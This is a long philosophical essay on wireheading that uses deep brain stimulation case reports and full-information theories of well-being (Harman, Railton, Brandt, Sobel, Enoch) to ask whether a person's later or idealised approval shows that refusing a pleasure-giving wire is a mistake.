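Some people have come to like a change that an electrode made in them. In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that send regular pulses of current to a chosen part of the brain. The patients below had the operation to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder, an illness that causes intrusive fears and repetitive rituals, so they were not wireheads. But their cases show how a person's approval of a change can depend on the stimulation that produced it.

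*A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a patient, Mr. B., who had been ill for 46 years. When he was about 60, surgeons put electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a forebrain region involved in motivation. Within six months his symptoms went from extremely severe to mild. He felt calm and confident, and began to call himself "Mr. B. II".

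Mr. B. had never cared much about music, but he had listened to the Rolling Stones, the Beatles and Dutch-language songs for decades. About half a year after the operation, he happened to hear Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio, and it moved him deeply. He bought all of Cash's CDs and DVDs, played almost nothing else for years and never tired of them. But whenever his stimulators ran down or accidentally switched off, he ignored Cash and went back to his old favourites.

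Mr. B. is a harmless, real-life version of Sotala's mind that prefers whichever state it is in. He lost interest in Johnny Cash when the battery went flat, which suggests that he hadn't just discovered a singer he was always going to love. It would be odd to insist that either the Stones or Johnny Cash was what he really wanted to hear all along.

The evidence comes from only one man, and from accidental interruptions rather than a planned test in which he did not know whether the current was on. The current may also have changed his taste only indirectly. Mantione and colleagues suggest that Cash's music may have suited his new confidence, as he paced the room to the songs feeling like the hero of a film.

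Another patient asked for more current. The science writer Lone Frank tells his story in *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, published in Nautilus. The patient was a 33-year-old German with obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe anxiety who had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens. After his stimulator needed a new battery, Matthis Synofzik, a neurologist in Tübingen, tried different voltages and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety from 1 to 10.

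At one volt his happiness was about 2 and his anxiety 8. At two volts they were 3 and 6. At four volts his happiness reached 10, his anxiety vanished, and he said it was like being high on drugs. Five volts felt "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose to 7. They agreed on three volts, which left him near normal on both scales. The next day, before going home, he asked Synofzik to turn the voltage up because he felt he needed to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks.

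Synofzik refused, telling the patient that permanent rapture might be unhealthy and that people may need room for their moods to rise and fall. The patient gave in, but he eventually stopped coming to his check-ups, and the doctors lost track of him.

This request is better evidence than a wirehead's would be. The man made it at the moderate setting, not while he was ecstatic, and he had already said that five volts was too much. His approval did not automatically rise with the current, so it could be evidence of which setting suited him. He may still have felt drawn to more stimulation. Helen Mayberg, a neurologist who pioneered the treatment for depression, warned Frank that people with electrodes in the reward system demand more and more current. Thomas Schlaepfer, a psychiatrist who stimulates part of that system in depressed patients, replied that too much current had at worst made his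 patients feel as if they had drunk too much coffee.

In "How Happy Is Too Happy?" (2012), Synofzik, Schlaepfer and the medical ethicist Joseph Fins discussed the German patient without claiming that he was wrong about what he wanted. They found nothing necessarily unethical about using stimulation to make people happier, but thought that its benefits were unproven and its costs high. They also argued that doctors need not exceed a therapeutic setting just because a patient asks, any more than they let patients set their own pacemakers. Frank objected that everyone is an expert on their own mood, while few people understand how to regulate a heartbeat.

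Damiaan Denys, a psychiatrist who helped report Mr. B.'s case, described a young woman whose compulsions had not improved after the operation but who suddenly felt very happy. She begged him to leave the settings alone because she finally felt well. Denys answered that his job was to rid her of her symptoms, not to make her happy, and turned the device off.

Schermer (2011), in *Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement*, thinks Denys was probably justified because she doubts that the woman's life was going better, not because doctors should never try to make people happy. If the woman's compulsions still kept her from working or having close relationships, she had gained a pleasant feeling and little else. But Schermer allows that a well-informed patient might reasonably prefer artificial happiness to being both disabled and miserable, and that the stimulation would then be good for that patient.

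Schermer also asks whether a preference produced by the current could be the woman's own. She is inclined to say yes, if the woman identifies with the change, knows and approves of how it came about, and was not forced or tricked into it. This view gives authority to the patient's judgement after the change, not before it. Other ethicists instead hold that a personality change is authentic only if the patient approved of it in advance.

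Even if Schermer is right, the later-approval argument still fails. If the woman's wish to keep the current is fully her own, Denys may have a good reason to take it seriously. But that wish, like Ruth's change of mind about the cottage, does not show that the woman was wrong before.

### How common are these changes?

Frederic Gilbert and two colleagues argued in 2018 that ethicists had made far too much of cases like these. *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality* (Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues, 2018) summarises their findings. Only 12.5% of the first-hand studies gave significant evidence that deep brain stimulation changes a patient's personality or sense of self. All eight studies that investigated such changes lacked a control group, so some patients may have changed because they had recovered. For example, a man who has been ill since childhood may find it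 hard to fit in when he is suddenly well.

Pugh and colleagues agree that these changes are probably rare, and explain why their cause is hard to identify. If a patient's personality changes without any improvement in symptoms, and changes back when the current is switched off, the current probably caused the change directly. If the symptoms and personality change together, the recovery could have caused the personality change. Mr. B. recovered and changed his taste in music, so his case is ambiguous. Denys's patient, who was happy although the symptoms had not improved, fits a direct effect better.

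Pugh and colleagues also cite interviews by Sanneke de Haan and others with people who had stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Some patients felt more like themselves afterwards, while others found some of their new behaviour alien. But the treatment did not seem to have changed their fundamental values. This makes it risky to assume that every wirehead would come to approve of wireheading, since someone could enjoy the stimulation and still think it a poor way to live.

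When a person approves of a change, it matters whether they were asked while it was affecting them. A person who takes a daily pill often decides whether to take the next one as the last one wears off. Deep brain stimulation runs continuously, so patients usually decide whether to continue while it is affecting them. Pugh and colleagues note that doctors may have to choose between what a patient wants with stimulation on and what they want with it off.

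### "I'll be glad I did it"

People rely on their future approval all the time, and often sensibly. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes an evening when she was deciding whether to work on a philosophy paper or go to a movie. She realised that if she worked, she would be glad the next day that she had, and concluded that she should work. By being glad you did something, she means preferring, all things considered, that you did it, not feeling cheerful about it.

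Harman thinks this was good reasoning, although it was not certain to give the right answer. She would be glad because working on the paper would make things go better for her, so her future gladness was a reliable sign of the better choice.

Sometimes the changed person's approval is obviously unreliable evidence that the change was good. Harman imagines a drug that would lead her to make terrible choices while keeping her happy with them and glad that she took it. If she knew this in advance, she would not take her future gladness as a reason to swallow the drug. A wire that distorted people's judgement would be similar, but a wirehead might be glad of the wire without having any false beliefs.

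Harman's more difficult cases involve people who will be thinking clearly. In one, a fourteen-year-old girl is considering having a baby. She knows that having one now would damage her education and that she would be a better mother later. She also knows that if she has a child now, she will love him and be glad he exists. Harman thinks this later preference would be reasonable, but that the girl should still wait.

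Similarly, suppose the parents of a deaf baby are deciding whether he should have a cochlear implant, a device that would give him some hearing. If they decide against it, they can expect to love the deaf adult he becomes and not wish he were different. Harman believes they would be right to feel this way, but that they should still choose the implant.

Her explanation is that people can gain reasons they do not have yet. The mother will be glad because she loves a particular child. At fourteen she does not have that child to love, so she cannot use that love as a reason to conceive him.

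Harman therefore rejects a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. According to this principle, you should prefer something now if you reasonably expect to prefer it later, provided that your later preference will be reasonable and you will not be in a worse position to know or judge things. But the preferences that are reasonable for you depend partly on whom you love and what sort of person you have become, and these things change. A similar principle might be true of beliefs, because the truth stays the same and you might treat your better-informed future self as an expert on it.

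If Harman is right, the refusal and the later preference can both be right, contrary to the third premise of the later-approval argument. The girl could be right at fourteen to prefer waiting and right at thirty to be glad that she did not wait. Similarly, someone could have good reasons to refuse the wire and, years later, good reasons to be glad that she had it.

Harman argues that even if this works only because love is special, once the general principle has failed, nobody has a reason to believe it in the remaining cases. She also discusses an example of Derek Parfit's that doesn't involve love. On Thursday, you would rather have a painful operation on Sunday than a more painful one on Saturday. On Sunday morning, you wake up unable to remember whether you have already had the Saturday operation, and you hope that you have, because then the pain would be over. You have learned nothing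 new about how much either operation hurts, yet neither preference seems mistaken.

Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, agrees that the parents' reasoning is bad, but she does not accept that it is worse to be deaf, and many deaf people would deny it. She thinks the parents' mistake is to consider only one possible future. Her clearest example is a story the journalist A. J. Liebling told about an old circus clown from the Fratellini family. The clown said on French television that when he was a child his father, "bless him", had broken his legs so that he would walk comically.

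The father may have been right that his son would be grateful, but he should not have broken the boy's legs. Howard argues that someone deciding for another person must consider how that person would feel in every relevant possible future. If the boy had grown up with healthy legs and become a baker, he would hardly have wished that his father had broken them.

Ana should therefore imagine being eighty after a life without the wire, as well as after a life with it. If she would be glad of her choice either way, her gladness does not help her choose. Comparing how glad she would be in each life does not help either. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and can barely support them. A fifth child would make the whole family considerably worse off. If Mary had him, she would find it unbearable to think of him not existing, whereas if she didn't, she would be only mildly glad to have been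 prudent. Harman thinks Mary should still not have the child. A wirehead would probably be more intensely glad than almost anyone, so Ana should be just as wary of choosing the life in which she would be gladder.

People who refused the wire and came to regret it would be more persuasive witnesses than wireheads, because no current would have shaped their opinion. Their regret would also bear on a principle Harman considers, that you should do something if you would reasonably be glad to have done it and would reasonably regret not doing it. None of her cases refutes this principle, although she leaves open whether others might. But nobody has ever had the chance to refuse a perfect wire, so we have no such testimony.

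### Does your future self count as much as you do?

One commenter on Sotala's post thought it silly to worry only about what your present self wants. The commenter argued that a potential future self matters just as much, so you should also change your preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Someone replied that a rock would be even easier to satisfy.

The first half of the comment is plausible. A thirty-year-old who spends all her money because she does not yet care about being old seems to be making a mistake. Parfit used this sort of intuition against subjectivists, who think a person's reasons depend on what they want. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, thinks Parfit was only partly right, but agrees that future reasons sometimes have authority over what we decide now. Subjectivists who have tried to answer Parfit disagree about whether present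 desires are the only fundamental sources of reasons.

But Ana's case differs from that of the thirty-year-old deciding whether to save for a pension. The thirty-year-old will want a warm house at seventy whether or not she saves, so if she doesn't, her future self will be cold. Ana will want the current only if she has the operation, so if she refuses, no future Ana will miss it. She can care about her future self as much as her present self and still have no reason to become someone who craves a current.

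New wants may still count. People sometimes join a choir hoping to come to love singing, and it is probably good for them if they do. But they already want to love singing when they join, whereas Ana does not want to love the wire.

Even if Ana counted both sets of wants equally, she would need a way to compare them. Another commenter suggested judging an outcome by both the earlier and the later preferences and using the more pessimistic result. But economists represent preferences with numbers whose scale is arbitrary. If you multiply all the numbers for one set by 0.01, they still represent the same preferences, but this can change which set gives the more pessimistic result. Ana therefore also needs a way to measure how strong a want is, and the strength of a craving seems a poor measure.

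### Giving people easier wants

If all that matters is that people get what they want, we can help them either by changing the world to suit their wants or by changing their wants to suit the world. In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke investigates whether preference utilitarians have any reason to favour changing the world. If Ben is starving, it seems obvious that we should give him food rather than make him want to die.

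Sometimes it seems right to change what a person wants. Zinke imagines a teenager, Ann, who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that lessons couldn't improve. Her parents might encourage her interest in painting, or introduce her to punk. Later, Ann wants to spend her honeymoon in the mountains and her husband wants to go to the sea. They can't afford both and refuse to go separately, so a good friend might try to persuade one of them to want what the other wants.

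Ann might object that she wants to be a pop star and also wants nobody to interfere with that ambition. Zinke replies on behalf of the preference utilitarian that someone could first change her want for non-interference, and then change the ambition without going against anything she wants. The reply is consistent, but it shows that a person's wants give them little protection against someone who is free to change them in the right order, as the anti-wirehead's surgeon could.

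Zinke then describes an extreme version of the idea, a "preference adjustment machine" that deletes every want the world does not satisfy and creates the strongest possible wants for whatever is already the case. If the last dinosaur died on a Tuesday, everyone connected to the machine passionately wants it to have died on a Tuesday. Nobody connected to it has any frustrated wants, so a preference utilitarian who did not care how wants were satisfied would have to connect everyone. Zinke finds this hard to accept, as most people probably would.

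The bliss-giving machine in denisbider's essay also satisfies people partly by rewriting them. Bliss feels good, which counts in the machine's favor, but that is again an argument from pleasure. Parfit described a case that leaves pleasure out, in which he injects you with an addictive drug. You then wake up every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and he gives you all the drugs you need to satisfy it. Your powerful desire would be satisfied every day, but it is hard to see how this would improve your life.

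Zinke suggests avoiding these results by satisfying people's actual preferences first and changing them only when they can't be satisfied. Under this rule, Ann's parents may steer her towards painting, but nobody may rewire Ana, who wants a life without a wire and can easily have it. But Zinke doubts that a preference utilitarian can justify the rule. The reasons for it seem to come from autonomy, or from the importance of being the author of your own wants, and these don't fit naturally into a theory on which only satisfaction matters.

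The philosopher Richard Arneson described a more personal version of the problem. In his example, he is married to Sam, devoted to his family and friends, and dedicated to philosophy and mountain biking. Someone offers him a pill that would immediately replace all these desires with desires only for casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. The new desires are easier to satisfy, so if he took the pill, more of his desires would be satisfied over his lifetime.

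If future satisfaction counts as much as present satisfaction, whichever desires produce it, Arneson should take the pill. He should also expect to be glad afterwards, because he would no longer love Sam. Rawls objected that such a view requires people to be ready "even to abandon attachments and loyalties" whenever this promises greater satisfaction overall. It is hard to see how someone devoted to Sam could be willing to stop caring about him for a slightly better supply of television.

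The pill's defender could call this reaction status quo bias. If Arneson had taken the pill years ago, he might just as firmly refuse an antidote that would make him love Sam again. But his attachment to Sam need not be a bias, just as the man who would not exchange his wife for a more charming stranger need not be biased.

Arneson himself thought that if a friend swallowed such a pill by accident, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake. Someone can agree that the new life is no worse and still deny that the pill corrected a mistake, because the friend has not found out that he never wanted to be with Sam.

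Someone who is already a wirehead, unlike someone deciding whether to become one, wants the current now, and a doctor who cuts it off against her will frustrates that want. Her later approval may therefore be a good reason to leave her alone, even if she had been right to refuse the operation. A rescuer might predict that she will thank him for unplugging her. But if she is like Sotala's mind and would approve of any state she was in, her thanks would prove no more than her earlier approval of the wire.

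## What a fully informed version of you would want

Ana refuses the wire, and wireheads' approval of it cannot show that she is wrong, because the current would have made them approve either way. The informed-preference argument relies instead on a hypothetical woman who has no wire in her head and is exactly like Ana except that she knows every relevant fact. If this woman would choose the wire, then according to the argument Ana really wants it too.

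Philosophers have mostly used this idea to explain what is good for people. On a full-information account, what is good for you is what you would want, or want for yourself, if you were fully informed and reasoning well. These accounts describe a procedure that starts with an actual person, adds information and sometimes better reasoning ability, and ends with what that person would then want.

### What goes in and what comes out

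Henry Sidgwick gave the first careful statement of this idea in *The Methods of Ethics*, while discussing Thomas Hobbes's view that people call "good" whatever they desire. Because people often desire things that disappoint them, Sidgwick suggested considering what they would desire if they had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of getting it. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) quotes the full formula, which adds that the person must think they can attain the thing by their own action. On this view, the stronger the desire would be, the more desirable the thing is. Heathwood notes that Sidgwick ultimately did not accept the view, but that it inspired John Rawls's theory that a person's good is the plan of life they would choose after careful reflection on all the relevant facts.

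The word "emotional" makes Sidgwick's forecast very demanding. A couple deciding whether to have a baby can look up how often babies wake at night. With Sidgwick's forecast, they would also know how it feels to be woken at three in the morning and how it feels when the baby first laughs.

Richard Brandt called his version "cognitive psychotherapy" in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). You take one of your desires and repeatedly call the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as you can, at moments when they could affect it. Only facts and logic may influence the desire, so praise, rewards and relaxation exercises are not allowed. Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive this process or if the process would produce it.

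Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, retells Brandt's example of a Harvard professor weighing a job offer from Los Angeles. Brandt advises him to ask which job he would prefer after cognitive psychotherapy. Suppose the professor is reluctant to leave only because he learned as a boy to connect famous universities with his father's approval. If he kept reminding himself that his father is dead and never cared for Harvard, the attachment might fade. If it did, Brandt would consider it irrational.

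Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, starts with an ordinary person, A, and imagines an improved version, A+. A+ knows A's body, mind, history and surroundings completely and vividly, has unlimited imagination, and never errs about the means to an end. A+ then says what he would want himself to want, or to seek, if he were back in A's position, rather than choosing for himself as A+.

| Account | What goes in | What comes out |
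|---|---|---|
| Sidgwick | A perfect forecast of how getting something would turn out and feel | What the person would then desire, and how strongly |
| Brandt | The available facts, called to mind vividly and repeatedly | The desires that survive, plus any new ones |
| Railton | Complete knowledge, unlimited imagination and faultless reasoning about means | What the person would want their uninformed self to want |

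Murphy (1999) points out that Sidgwick and Railton require perfect or full information, while Brandt requires only established facts. Others require even less. According to Sobel, Bernard Williams would remove only false beliefs, such as that of a man who reaches for a glass of petrol thinking it is gin. David Lewis required the person to imagine the options accurately, but not to know every truth.

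These differences affect what the accounts imply about Ana. If she has no false beliefs about the wire, there are none to correct, but a perfect forecast of her feelings might still change what she wants.

### Lonnie and the glass of milk

Railton illustrates his account with Lonnie, who is travelling abroad and feels miserable. Lonnie wants to settle his stomach and craves something familiar, a tall glass of milk. He is homesick, but he is also dehydrated, which travellers often fail to notice. Milk is hard to digest, so it would upset his stomach further and worsen his dehydration. Plenty of clear fluids would soon make him feel better and even help with the homesickness.

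Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, knows all this. He also knows how unpleasant Lonnie would find the clear fluids and what would happen to Lonnie without them. Lonnie-Plus would therefore want to want clear fluids if he were in Lonnie's place. Railton concludes that clear fluids are good for Lonnie and milk is not, whatever Lonnie craves.

Railton thinks this fact about Lonnie can explain what happens to him. He adds a second traveller, Tad, who is just as ill but wants clear fluids and drinks them. Tad perks up and Lonnie stays listless, because Tad's wants fitted his interests better.

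People can also learn from such results. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) describes how Lonnie might happen to drink clear fluids, feel better, and gradually come to want them whenever he is ill. His wants would move towards his interests without anyone explaining dehydration to him.

This kind of learning is reliable only if the things that strengthen a want are also good for the person. The woman with the stimulator in her thalamus also learned from experience, but she learned to want something that was harming her. Someone with a wire could learn to want its stimulation in much the same way as Lonnie learns to want water, even though the stimulation might not be good for them.

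### Why the advisor only advises

We can't simply define what is good for Lonnie as whatever Lonnie-Plus wants for himself, because Lonnie-Plus differs from Lonnie in ways that affect what he wants. For example, Lonnie-Plus doesn't want any more information, since he already has all of it. The simpler definition would therefore imply that no information could be good for Lonnie, even though he badly needs some.

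Philosophers call this mistake the conditional fallacy. It means defining a fact about a person by what would be true under certain conditions, when bringing about those conditions would change that fact. Railton does not use the name, but he designed the advisor in his account to avoid the problem.

Ana wants to finish her research. A fully informed Ana would already know how it turns out, so she would have no reason to do it and might find a life of pure pleasure more tempting. We could learn nothing from that about the actual Ana, who does not know the answers and wants to find them. Railton asks instead whether the informed Ana would want the *uninformed* Ana to give up her research and accept wireheading.

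James Griffin gave a similar example, which Heathwood discusses. If Griffin knew all about caviar, he might come to love it. But he lacks that knowledge, so giving him caviar now would not benefit him. An advisor can take this into account and recommend that he eat something else for dinner or gradually train his palate.

The advisor does not remove the difficulty entirely. Railton admits that A+ might be psychologically unable to set aside his own desires when he imagines being A again. He compares this to a measurement problem. Even asking people about their preferences can alter them, and giving someone complete knowledge is a far bigger disturbance. He does not think this is a reason to give up, but he says we need a theory of how much the procedure disturbs what it measures.

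An advisor might also be unkind. Heathwood imagines one who finds his uninformed self pathetic and thinks, "If I'm ever that ignorant and uncultivated, then shoot me." Richard Arneson suggested requiring the advisor to aim only at the person's well-being. But Heathwood points out that this seems to make the theory circular, because what is good for Lonnie would then be whatever someone who wants what is good for Lonnie would want for him.

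### A hidden want or a new standard?

Lonnie wants to feel better but has a false belief about how to do so, much like Ruth with her damp cottage. He has no hidden wish for clear fluids. Lonnie-Plus recommends them because he knows they would help Lonnie feel better, which Lonnie already knows he wants.

On Railton's account, facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances make water good for him, and Lonnie-Plus's recommendation merely reflects those facts. Railton compares this to radioactive decay. Suppose the laws of physics fix the chance of a certain event in a lump of uranium at one in five. A perfectly informed physicist would be 20% confident that the event will happen, but her confidence doesn't make the chance one in five.

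Railton therefore distinguishes a person's wants from their interests, which the informed-preference argument treats as the same. Lonnie's wants include his craving for milk, while his interests are what an informed version of him would want him to seek. If Ana's advisor recommended the wire, Railton could conclude that the wire was in Ana's interest, but he would have no reason to say that Ana already wanted it.

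Brandt openly proposed a new standard. Loeb (1995) explains that Brandt wanted to replace the phrase "the best thing to do" with "the rational thing to do", because he thought the new phrase kept everything that was clear in the old one. A person may accept or reject this proposal, but it cannot reveal desires she already had without knowing it.

Sobel comes closest to defending the idea that an informed person knows what you *really* want. His example is a woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing how badly suited they are. Sobel grants that she wants to marry him, but says her desire is not, in a sense, for the marriage as it would really be, because she would lose that desire if she pictured the marriage accurately. He thinks this is what people mean when they later say they did not really want something.

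This explains the bride's regret well, but it is less helpful to someone arguing for the wire. If Ana's refusal rests on a false picture of the wire, then in Sobel's sense she has not really refused the wire as it is. It does not follow that she wants it, just as a man who refused a job because he misread the salary does not necessarily want the job. Sobel's own examples fit this. He says that eating pineapple could benefit him if he would love it on tasting it, even though he has no desire for it now.

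In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli contrasts the theories he defends with an evidential account, on which the preferences of well-informed people who judge well are reliable signs of what is good for them but do not define it. Ana could then treat the opinion of her informed self as expert testimony. It could give her a reason to think again, but it could also be wrong, and she could ask how her informed self had reached it.

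So the fourth premise of the informed-preference argument, that what you would prefer with full knowledge is what you really want, is a stronger claim than most of these accounts make. A defender of the wire would do better to argue that Ana is wrong about what is good for her. That argument still requires her informed preference to have some authority, which several philosophers have doubted.

### Facts that move people in the wrong way

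Velleman's objection to Brandt is that people can represent the same facts in different ways and feel differently about them as a result. A surgeon can tell a patient that ninety people in a hundred survive an operation, or that ten die, and the patient may agree after the first description but refuse after the second. The question of what he would want if he represented the facts vividly may have no answer until someone specifies *how* he represents them.

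Wireheading is especially prone to this problem. A writer could accurately describe a year of wireheading as twelve months of joy or as twelve months in a chair, and Ana might be tempted by the first description and appalled by the second.

Giving the advisor every description works for the surgeon's patient, who can see that the two figures amount to the same thing and stop being swayed by the wording. It might not work for Ana, because the joy and the chair are both real features of the life, and she could attend to both and still not know how much each should move her.

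Railton has some reason to hope that full knowledge would usually settle what a person would want. People with very different desires tend to have very different beliefs, and as their beliefs become more alike, so do their desires. If someone's beliefs were completely fixed, most of their desires might be fixed too. But he calls this a big "if", and Velleman argues that two people could agree on every fact and still picture those facts differently.

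The other reply is to accept that there may be no single answer. Railton allows that an advisor might find several sets of wants equally appealing, so that several lives would be equally good for the person. In a LessWrong discussion, *Against Utilitarianism*, one contributor suggested that if some equally well-informed versions of him would recommend one life and some another, the two lives are probably incomparable. This seems reasonable, but it does not help to show that Ana is mistaken to refuse the wire, since half of her possible advisors might refuse it too.

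Allan Gibbard raised a different problem with vividness. Suppose you like eating with friends but would lose your appetite if you vividly pictured what was happening inside everyone's digestive system. Brandt counted a fact as relevant if thinking about it would affect what you want, so he could not easily exclude this one. Yet it would be absurd to conclude that your wish to have dinner with friends is irrational.

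Brandt could reply that the disgust would wear off with repetition, as it presumably does for most medical students. But it might not wear off for everyone, and the value of going to a dinner party should not depend on whether it does. Railton's version works better because your advisor, though he may be too disgusted to eat, knows that you won't be thinking about intestines at dinner. He can therefore want you to go and enjoy yourself.

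The same reply applies to someone who accepts the wire in principle but feels sick when she pictures the electrode going in. Her disgust may only be a reaction to the thought of brain surgery. An advisor could discount it, just as he would discount the disgust of a patient who needed a heart valve. But if Ana is repelled by the thought of not caring what happens to her sister, her disgust is connected with something she values, and the advisor would need a reason to discount it.

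Loeb's more general objection is that information can change what a person wants by a causal route unrelated to its content. Suppose that learning every fact about the world, including every famine and every murder, leaves Ana's advisor so depressed that she would accept any anaesthetic. She now recommends the wire because of her depression, which a blow to the head might also have caused, and not because she has discovered anything in the wire's favour.

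*Brandt's Instrumentalism* makes a related complaint about cognitive psychotherapy, which is that Brandt confuses conditioning with deliberation. Repeating a fact until a childhood association fades may be a good way to get rid of an unhealthy desire, but being healthy is not the same as being rational. A man might lose his fear of dogs by spending every afternoon with one, without considering any argument about dogs.

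Railton accepts part of this. He says that when a person drops a desire because the facts do not support it, the change may be "merely psychological" rather than required by reason or logic. He thinks a theory that explains value by ordinary facts about people has to start from such changes. People do feel that it counts against a desire if they would not want to have it on full reflection.

But that feeling depends on how the reflection works. The Harvard professor would probably be glad to learn that his attachment would not survive knowing the truth about his father. It would matter less to him that the attachment would not survive two thousand hours of repeating that truth to himself, if by then he would be tired of thinking about anything.

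In *How to be a Subjectivist*, Sobel (2017) says that a good procedure must not decide in advance which things are worth wanting. A procedure could meet that condition and still be arbitrary, for example by giving special authority to what you want on Tuesdays, while wearing a hat, or on heroin. A good procedure should also reveal what the person genuinely cares about, and Sobel thinks it will favour attitudes that respond to things as they are.

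By this standard the depressed advisor should not count, because her acceptance of the wire is not a response to what the wire is like. The standard also excludes anyone who approves of the wire only because the current is on, who is in a similar position to the person on heroin. Sobel adds that people can be wrong about which procedure would reveal their real concerns, so Ana cannot reject an advisor's verdict merely because she dislikes it. But his answer to Loeb relies on a distinction between responding to the content of a fact and merely being changed by it, which still needs explaining.

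### Why idealize at all?

David Enoch's "Why Idealize?" (2005) challenges every version of the procedure. Subjectivists believe that things are good for people because people want them. Enoch asks why, if that is so, anyone should consult the wants of an imaginary person instead of the real one.

Enoch compared asking what a fully informed version of you would want to checking a watch. You might replace the battery first, because there is a correct time and a new battery makes the watch more likely to show it. If the correct time were simply whatever the watch showed, there would be no point in replacing the battery. Similarly, improving a person's wants makes sense if those wants track an independent truth about what is good, but subjectivists deny that there is one.

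Subjectivists might say that informed wants simply give more believable results. Enoch replied that without some better reason, they are just adjusting their theory until they get the answers they like. He thought this left them stuck, because they had a good reason to rely on actual wants, which give the wrong answer about Lonnie's milk, but none to rely on informed wants, which give better answers.

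Sobel answered that informed wants have a better claim to be about the thing wanted. He imagines a careful test to find out which ice cream someone likes best. She cleans her palate between flavours, and the testers vary the order and make sure she is equally hungry each time. They do not need to know in advance which flavour is best, or even to believe that one is. The precautions are meant only to let her taste each flavour as it is, without a lingering taste of toothpaste, for example. The procedure does track an independent fact, as Enoch said it must, but the fact is what the ice cream tastes like, not how good it is for her.

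He also doubted that subjectivists had rigged their theory to give the answers they liked. A standard complaint about full-information accounts is that nobody can work out what a fully informed person would want, and someone rigging a theory would be unlikely to choose a test whose results are so hard to predict.

Enoch had suggested that if a person's good has to suit her as she actually is, her actual wants should determine it. Sobel replied that visitors to a town ask locals where to eat, and don't dismiss the advice as irrelevant to them just because they had no prior desire for that restaurant. Enoch returned to the dispute in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, whose title suggests that Sobel had not persuaded him.

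Sobel's example closely resembles the one Wei Dai gave Sotala, and it invites the same response, that the taster already wanted the flavour she would enjoy most. An anonymous referee raised this worry with Sobel, who replied correctly that Enoch was making a different objection, but that reply leaves the worry unanswered. Ana's wish to do her own research may be more like a wish for ice cream that is not blue.

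Sobel himself says subjectivism is most convincing about matters of taste, such as whether to wear flannel or cotton pyjamas. If Ana were choosing between two wires that felt slightly different, it would be hard to argue with her informed preference. But choosing between a wire and a career is a matter of taste only for someone who cares only about how each would feel.

The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that both sides have overlooked the different roles that idealizing can play. He thinks subjectivists should idealize people's attitudes, but not in the way most of them do. We might correct for Ana's haste and inconsistency to find out what she cares about now, or we might give her new experiences and find out what she cares about afterwards. The first approach seems closer to the idea that her own attitudes determine what is good for her.

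Heathwood thinks a theory based on wants doesn't need to idealize them. He imagines longing for a slice of cherry pie, not knowing that he has become allergic to cherries. Satisfying this want seems bad for him, so perhaps only informed wants should count. Heathwood replies that eating the pie is good for him in itself but bad for him overall, because being ill will frustrate many of his other wants. The same reply works for Lonnie, whose actual want to feel better counts against drinking the milk, so we don't need to ask what Lonnie-Plus would want.

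Other philosophers favour some actual wants over others. Donald Hubin relies on intrinsic wants. According to Enoch, Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, relies on the wants a person identifies with more strongly. Enoch replied that Hubin and Noggle too must explain why only some wants count.

A theory based on actual wants may still not favour Ana's refusal. Heathwood notes that such a theory can rank lives by the total wants satisfied in each, or by how much the person wants to lead each life as a whole. Ana most wants a life without the wire, but the wirehead life might contain more satisfied wants in total, as Arneson's would after the pill.

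### More recent disputes

Zhuang argues that Railton's account fails for things people want for their own sake. His example is David, who is miserable in a foreign city and wants to turn on the radio, unaware of a music festival near his flat. If music is good for David in itself, it is unclear how anyone could tell that a fully informed David would want him to go to the festival.

If nobody could tell, Zhuang thinks, the account rests on an unexplained personal desire and may be circular. If we could tell because David already loves music, then what is good for him depends more on his present state of mind than Railton wanted. And if we could tell only because a fully informed David *would* love music, it is unclear why this should matter to the actual David, who may feel nothing when he hears it.

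Not knowing what the advisor would say seems the least serious of these problems, since a fact can exist without anyone knowing it. The last problem is much more serious, because it raises the same difficulty as Griffin's caviar example. Railton can answer that the facts about David include his *ability* to acquire a taste for music, just as the facts about Lonnie include his ability to acquire new tastes. This would give David a reason to go to the festival if he could easily come to love it.

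But Ana could acquire a taste for the wire more easily than anyone acquires a taste for music. She could also become an anti-wirehead and seek agony. So something is not good for a person just because she could acquire a taste for it. Her advisor must also want her to acquire it, which depends on what else the advisor cares about on her behalf.

*Internalism and Prudential Value* (Hawkins, 2019) relies less on what attracts the person beforehand. Hawkins gives the example of Samia, a newspaper writer who gets no pleasure from writing, feels drained by it and sees no value in it. It is hard to believe that writing is good in itself for Samia. Hawkins concludes that something can be good in itself for you at a given time only if you respond positively to it, or would if you were aware of it. But she applies this condition to goods a person already has, not to those the person might choose.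 The best choice may require such large changes that the person does not recognise it as good at all.

A defender of the wire could say that Ana is in this position, because she sees nothing good in the wirehead's life but would respond to it very positively once she was living it. This argument is more promising than the claim that she secretly wants the wire. But for Hawkins a positive response is necessary and may not be enough, so the defender would still have to show that the life was good. Ana's wish to finish her research could also lead to a life she would respond to positively.

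Even Sobel has since explored a mixed theory. Steven Wall and Sobel (2020) favour a view on which some goods depend on a person's attitudes and others do not, and not every benefit has to resonate with the person who gets it. If they are right, the wire's pleasure could be good for Ana even if her advisor had no interest in it, and giving up her friends and work could still be a loss to her even if her advisor was enthusiastic about the wire.

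### What the facts could tell Ana

Suppose Ana's advisor knows every fact about the wire that people could write down. The advisor knows whether it acts on the brain's systems for liking or only increases "wanting", how long the pleasure lasts, how often the device fails, and how Ana's family would cope. She has also read all the research on forecasting and knows why Ana flinches at the thought of the operation.

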